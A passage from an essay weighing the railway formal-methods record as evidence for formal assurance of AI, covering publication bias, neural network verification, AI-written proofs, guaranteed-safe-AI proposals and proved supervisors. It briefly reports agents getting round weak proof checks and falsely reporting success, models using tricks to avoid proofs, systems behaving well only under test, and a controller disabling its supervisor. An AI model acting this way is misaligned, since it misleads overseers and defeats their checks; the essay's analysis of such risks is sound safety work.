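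Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 projects succeed. The teams publish eight successes and, on average, 1.6 failures, so the apparent success rate is 8/9.6, or 83 per cent, while the true rate is 20 per cent.

The general formula is:

apparent rate = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that teams publish, and b is the share of failures that they publish. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of successes for each failure:

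apparent odds = true odds × a / b

In the example, a/b is 0.40/0.02, or 20. A true success rate of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, which is 83 per cent again. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so secrecy does not distort the apparent success rate on average if it hides successes and failures equally. The table shows the apparent rate for different ratios.

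| True success rate | Successes 20 times as likely to appear | 5 times as likely | Equally likely | Half as likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 99% | 95% | 80% | 67% |

The last column shows what happens if companies are more secretive about their successes than their failures. A method that works four times out of five would then seem to work only two times out of three.

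If ter Beek and colleagues have not overlooked anything, the railway literature contains no reports of substantial failures, so its apparent success rate is 100 per cent. If nobody writes about failures, the apparent rate will be 100 per cent for any true rate above zero, whether one project in twenty succeeded or all of them did.

The 18 papers on product development can't show whether failures are common without some knowledge of how often teams publish them. The following estimates assume that each paper describes a separate project and that all 18 report success. If successes are 20 times as likely to be published as failures, a true success rate of 50 per cent gives a (20/21)^18, or 42 per cent, chance that all 18 papers report success. A true rate of 20 per cent gives a chance of (5/6)^18, or about 4 per cent, which would count against so low a rate. But if teams publish only 0.5 per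 cent of failures instead of 2, the ratio rises to 80, and a true rate of 20 per cent also gives a 42 per cent chance of 18 successes.

### Safe railways without proof

Even an accurate success rate would not show whether formal proof makes railways safer. In their remarks on mergers, ter Beek and colleagues write that all the companies "were successfully building safe products, each with their own method". That includes companies that did not use formal methods. If they are right, a proved line's safe record, such as Line 14's decades without a known dangerous failure, doesn't distinguish it from lines whose suppliers relied on testing.

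The remark is probably too generous to the other methods. In Britain, interlocking data that engineers had checked by reading and testing caused unsafe failures on site, and RATP's proofs exposed dangerous faults in software that had passed its suppliers' validation. But nobody has published a matching count of the dangerous faults that remained in proved systems, which a comparison would also need.

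Two such counts could still mislead, because operators that choose proof differ from others in many ways. Suppose strict operators, who check everything twice, have 100 systems and ordinary operators have another 100. A strict operator's system enters service with one dangerous fault on average and an ordinary operator's with five, whether or not proof was used. Strict operators use proof on 80 of their systems and ordinary operators on 20 of theirs.

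| | Strict operators' systems | Ordinary operators' systems | Total faults | Faults per system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved | 80 | 20 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Not proved | 20 | 80 | 420 | 4.2 |

The proved systems have 57 per cent fewer faults, although proof had no effect. RATP resembles the strict operators in this example, since it validated Line 14's software a second time by other methods. The comparison could also understate the benefit of proof. If operators use proof only on their most difficult systems, the proved ones may have more faults than the rest even though proof removed many.

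Ter Beek and colleagues describe one study that did compare projects. Its researchers evaluated an industrial project that used a formal method and compared its good results for code quality and productivity with those of 13 similar projects. But those 13 had used other formal methods, such as B. The comparison can help a company choose between formal methods, but it doesn't show what a company gains by using one rather than none.

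Operators are unlikely to choose at random which metro lines get formal proof, but a supplier could give two teams copies of the same finished software, one to prove it and the other to test it in the usual way. The supplier would record the dangerous faults each team found and the hours each spent. Neither team would have the advantage of going last, which proof had on SACEM. The experiment would be expensive and would have to cover more than one program, but suppliers could keep the details as confidential as they are now by publishing only the totals.

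### What a few selected successes can establish

Line 14 is enough to show that a program of industrial size can be proved, no matter how many other projects failed.

Individual faults are also good evidence. When a model checker prints a sequence of events that would let points move under a train, engineers can replay the sequence on the software to see whether it happens. If it does, the fault is real, even if someone chose the project for publicity. But engineers can't infer from that fault how often such faults occur in other software.

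The problems reported in showcase projects may be the most trustworthy part of the record, because people chose these projects for having gone well. RATP found a great many errors in the data for Line 14, even though the project had the operator's backing and its own tools. SACEM's engineers found the proofs cumbersome despite help from the method's inventor. A project with less support would probably have had at least as much trouble.

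Successes alone are much less useful for explaining why proof worked. SACEM and Line 14 had the same determined customer, but that does not establish that proof succeeds when the customer insists on it. Projects that failed may have had determined customers too, and nobody can check without a record of them. Ter Beek and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they ask what other industries could learn from railways. They attribute much of the railway sector's investment to the recommendations in its standards, and concede that this gives other industries no concrete advice on how to introduce formal methods.

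## What the railway record implies for formal assurance of AI

Line 14 shows that a team can prove an industrial program, but people who want formal assurance of AI may have something quite different in mind. They make at least three claims:

- engineers can prove properties of a trained neural network;
- AI can write proofs and proved programs cheaply;
- an AI system that acts in the world can come with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

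Good evidence for one of these claims says little about the others.

### Proving properties of a trained network

A neural network consists of many small calculations, called neurons, whose numbers come from training instead of from an engineer's rules. A verifier takes a range of possible inputs and tries to prove that the output stays within a permitted range. Here is a network with two neurons, h1 and h2:

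```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The verifier first calculates that the neurons h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. These ranges alone would allow y to be as high as 2, so the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h2 is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h1 is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every permitted x.

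Each neuron may need to be split into two cases, so a network with 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The number of cases grows in the same way with the number of variables in a railway interlocking. The leading tools for neural networks avoid most of the splits by calculating tighter ranges for the neurons' values.

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven. They still call neural network verification an "open problem", and the tasks they set give an idea of its present scale:

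| Application | Network | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each | Ten stated properties of the advice to turn |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Control tasks with two to six state variables | The certificate holds in every state within given bounds |
| Photographs, small transformer | Two or three layers, three attention heads | Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range does not change the answer |
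| Objects seen by an indoor robot | Four or six layers | Moving the camera by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre does not change the answer |
| Photographs, large network | 138 million parameters | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not change the answer |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | Two layers, 128 hidden neurons | Rewordings of a question stay in the same class |

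The collision-avoidance and control tasks look most like railway problems because they have few inputs and someone has written down what the network must never do. Most of the image tasks concern robustness, meaning that a small change to a particular picture does not change the network's answer. A proof of robustness for one photograph of a red signal doesn't cover the same signal in fog or from another angle. It also doesn't show that the answer is right unless a person has labelled that photograph.

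The chatbot task is also narrower than it sounds. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The verifier checks only the small network, not the language model, and does so over a box containing the lists for a question and a set of automatically generated rewordings. Other rewordings may lie outside the box, so the proof may not cover them.

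Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as Matra wrote Line 14's program in a form suited to proof, but this can reduce accuracy. One network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent. The share of photographs for which a verifier could also prove robustness fell from 66.0 to 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the tool that won in 2026 left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds on each.

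The organisers take errors in the verifiers seriously, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. One set of tasks has answers known in advance, and another contains hidden violations that ordinary searches tend to miss. Rounding is a further problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step, so near a boundary the network's output can contradict the proof. Line 14's proved software largely avoided this problem because it used whole numbers.

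### Programs and proofs written by AI

AI has made much faster progress at proving ordinary software correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that proved software is rare because writing proofs by hand is laborious. Earlier systems guided a language model through a search that researchers had designed. In this study, the researchers gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, a whole lemma (an intermediate statement needed for a larger proof) and let it choose its own approach to the proof.

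*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many copies of the same agent working in parallel on a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The development has reached 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and proved security software in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proof. The paper estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. That estimate comes from the team's own project, so it has the same weakness as the savings that railway suppliers report.

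Other evidence is less favourable. According to *PROMISE* (2026), AI methods often prove fewer than 30 per cent of the mid-level lemmas in large existing developments such as the operating-system kernel seL4. Success with single functions may not carry over to whole systems because, as *Vero* (2026) explains, a proof about one function can depend on lemmas about many others, and changing one function can invalidate proofs throughout the program. The xv6 work is more recent than the results that *PROMISE* summarises and suggests that agents are overcoming some of these difficulties, but it is only one project.

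### What cheaper proof would relieve

Proof took about a third of the validation effort on SACEM, so even effortless proof could not have saved more than that. The team would still have had to write the new specification, which exposed the differences found late.

The saving would still help, especially teams with a deadline, such as the one on KVS. It might also let an infrastructure manager with too little work for a team of proof specialists rely on a few people who can read a specification and have an agent run the prover.

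AI could also write specifications, but whether people must check them depends on their purpose. If an agent proposes a false invariant for British interlocking data, the prover fails to show that every rule preserves it, and only time is wasted. Similarly, the xv6 developers mostly don't have to trust the specifications of individual functions, because Rocq would reject the main theorem if those specifications didn't fit together.

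A mistake in the main theorem is much more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed, as it did with SACEM's incomplete Hoare assertions. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a key-derivation routine that had its parts in the wrong order, both of which passed the proofs. In such a case, according to the paper, "the relevant property had never been specified".

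*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) expects human reviewers to stop reading code and proofs and to concentrate on whether a specification of perhaps 25 lines describes what people want. That is probably the right focus, but a short specification isn't necessarily easy to review, because the hardest mistake to notice is a missing line.

Cheaper proof would not correct false assumptions or wrong data either, such as the speed limit at La Milesse.

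AI-written proofs also require a more robust checker. On Line 14, nobody was trying to get a false proof past Atelier B. An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may find a loophole that an honest engineer would never look for. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, one agent got round a weak check and reported success. Modern proof assistants reduce this danger by passing every proof through a small program called a kernel, which is easier to examine than the thousands of rules in the prover Siemens used. But the kernel doesn't check whether the agent has quietly weakened the statement it was supposed to prove.

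### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability that it fails to.

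Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing cannot give enough confidence in dangerous systems. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They therefore want developers of the most dangerous systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

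They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. They add that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is less convincing. A skilled driver can predict traffic well without being able to write the predictions down as equations, and a dangerous AI system could likewise rely on a model that nobody can read or check.

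In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI that is at least as capable as people. They argue that even a highly intelligent machine cannot prove something false, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write programs, provided that secure hardware runs only programs with a valid proof of safety. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI.

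Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs deployed under this scheme "will generally not be neural networks", because networks' inner workings are too messy to verify. AI would instead translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. Their proposal is therefore closer to Line 14 than to the verification competition, but no railway project needed this translation step. The Paris engineers, for example, started from rules that people already understood.

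The strength of such a guarantee depends on the world model as well as the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proved system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of safety of about 92 per cent over one day, but only about 7 per cent over 30 days. The system may do much better, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But for the formula alone to guarantee that the system stays within the failure rate allowed at SIL 4, the model could be wrong at most once in about 360 billion steps.

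### Dickson's objections and a railway counterexample

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool covered only software faults, which by one estimate account for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

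Many AI risks also involve human bodies or minds, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good enough model, measuring a body in enough detail to start the simulation would be extremely hard. A customer who received a proof about a DNA synthesis machine would still need to know that their machine matched the one in the proof.

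Dickson also writes that no engineered system today comes with a guarantee of this kind. CLEARSY's work on the Flushing Line in New York is a partial counterexample, since it combined a world model, a specification and a proof for a working railway. But it also fits Dickson's view that people can at best prove things about an approximation of the world, because the proof applies only if the railway satisfies CLEARSY's assumptions.

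A commenter on Dickson's article replied that Dickson attacks a more extreme proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, because nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA machine that refuses to make certain known pathogens. The reply is fair for that machine, which resembles the railway approach of choosing a narrow property that people can state. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would bound the risk of harm from any sequence, using a model of how molecules cause disease, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

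In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar position. He thinks proofs about the effects of DNA are far beyond current science, but he likes the idea of AI writing formally verified software. He does not think such software can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

### Conditions that railways had

The railway proofs benefited from conditions that many AI applications lack:

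| | Interlocking or train protection | General-purpose AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What someone would have to prove | Rules that people wrote, mostly with whole numbers and true-or-false values | A calculation with a vast number of trained values |
| Hazard | Precise, such as two conflicting routes set together | Often vague, such as harmful advice |
| Surroundings | Fixed track, known trains and trained staff | Whatever users ask for and whatever the system can reach |
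| Safe state | Usually a stopped train | Depends on the task, and sometimes there is none |
| Opposition | Staff who normally want the protection to work | Users, and perhaps the system itself, may look for gaps |

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the same advice can help one person and harm another, so proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of the circumstances. People also disagree about what counts as harmful in borderline cases. An engineer could replace "harmful" with something measurable, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a capable system optimising for the list may satisfy it and still do harm. A signalling program does not search for ways to cause a collision while obeying the rule against setting conflicting routes.

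Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited safety properties, and level 7 covers everything people might want in every context. The railway proofs belong at about level 3. They are good evidence that people can work at that level, but they can't show that level 7 is possible.

A safe state is also of limited use unless the system can detect when to enter it. Train protection can compare a speed with a limit, whereas somebody has to define which questions a chatbot should refuse, even though refusing is always possible and usually harmless. For a self-driving car, the safe state itself is hard to define, because switching off the controller on a motorway would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe condition. This is harder than stopping a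 train with its emergency brake, because other cars keep moving around the stopped one.

### A small proved supervisor

The best argument from railways to AI is that a separate protection system can supervise a controller that has not been proved safe. Drivers on the RER A were complicated and unpredictable, and nobody proved that they would always brake in time, but SACEM could override them. The same arrangement could supervise a neural network that drives a train to save energy.

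Suppose d is the distance to the point the train must not pass and v is its speed. The supervisor checks the train every t seconds. In that time the controller can accelerate by at most a, and the emergency brake slows the train by at least b. The supervisor lets the controller continue only if:

d ≥ v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b)

The first two terms are the furthest the train can travel before the next check. The last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with t equal to one second and both a and b equal to 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 20 + 0.5 + 220.5, or 241 metres. If it has less, the supervisor brakes at once, and the previous check ensured that there would be enough room to stop. If the train starts with enough room to stop, it will never pass the point, whatever the controller does.

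The proof doesn't depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so the controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters. This is an advantage over verifying the network itself.

The supervisor still depends on assumptions. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking rate, a train that starts to brake 240 metres before the limit will need 400 metres to stop. The controller must also be unable to switch the supervisor off or change the speed it reads. Engineers can ensure this with separate equipment when the controller is a network that only sends commands to a motor. It is much harder with an AI agent that can write programs and use the same computers as its supervisor.

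Several nearer-term proposals in the AI literature have this form. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest remote shutdown switches for AI hardware. Each concerns a narrow action that a device can block. These measures could prevent particular disasters even if nobody proves anything about the AI system itself. But a supervisor protects only against the hazards in its specification, just as train protection does nothing about a fire on board.

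### Language models outside the safety function

ter Beek and colleagues recommend an even more cautious division for railways. They do not expect language models to run inside safety-critical equipment, because the models are too unpredictable. Engineers would instead use them as aids during development, for example to turn written requirements into formulas, explain why a proof failed or suggest invariants. Formal tools would check the results, and suppliers would continue to test and audit their systems as the standards require. This would avoid the need to certify the language model itself. Prover Technology is already working on AI that helps its tools search for proofs.

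The arrangement works well for suggested invariants, which the prover can reject, but it is riskier for requirements. Suppose a written rule says that points must stay locked until the whole train has passed, and a language model produces a formula that allows them to unlock when the front has passed. The formula is consistent, and a program may satisfy it. A formal tool will find the mistake only if engineers compare the formula with something independent, such as an existing model of train movements or a second formalisation by someone who hasn't seen the first.

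ter Beek and colleagues recognise this danger. They warn that users may trust convincing but incorrect output, and they want railway and formal methods experts to check it independently. La Milesse is a reason to take that advice seriously, because the wrong speed there got past its checkers partly by looking normal. Text from a language model usually looks normal too.

### Five questions for a claim

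The railway record suggests asking five things about any claim of formal assurance: how many attempts there were, what was proved, under which assumptions, who reported the result, and what it was compared with. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case. It gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs together with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. These rates are a year old, and newer models probably do better.

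Bursuc and colleagues report the number of attempts more clearly than almost any study in the railway literature. They collected 12,504 specifications, kept 10,868 after quality checks, and reported failures as well as successes. Their headline success rate of 82 per cent is for the language with the best results. The average across all three languages, weighted by the number of usable tasks, is 42 per cent.

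Models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would solve 83 per cent of tasks within five. Retrying does no harm when the specification is right, because a correct proof is equally good on any attempt, but it gives a model more chances to find a gap in a bad specification.

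In several of the main sources, most of the proof tasks given to models involve a single function. One example is adding two numbers written as binary strings, where the result must be a valid binary string with the right value. This is a useful exercise, but it is much simpler than verifying a train controller whose parts depend on one another.

The proofs assume that each specification correctly describes what people want, but in a random sample of specifications that AI had translated between languages, the researchers found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the result be in order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list. The study's quality checks removed many faulty specifications before the experiment, but engineers on a real project would have to find and repair them. The researchers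 also had to block tricks that models used to avoid doing the proof.

Tegmark is one of the study's thirteen researchers, and most of the others work at the Beneficial AI Foundation. He had argued two years earlier that proof was the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI, so he had an interest in a good result. But the tasks and results are public and outsiders can rerun the experiment, whereas only the companies can check the savings reported for the Canarsie Line or the faults that PERF found.

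The main comparison is with earlier models. On a related Dafny task, where the program is already written and the model only has to complete the proof, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. This is strong evidence of rapid progress in writing proofs, but it doesn't show whether the resulting software is safer than software that people write and test in the usual way.
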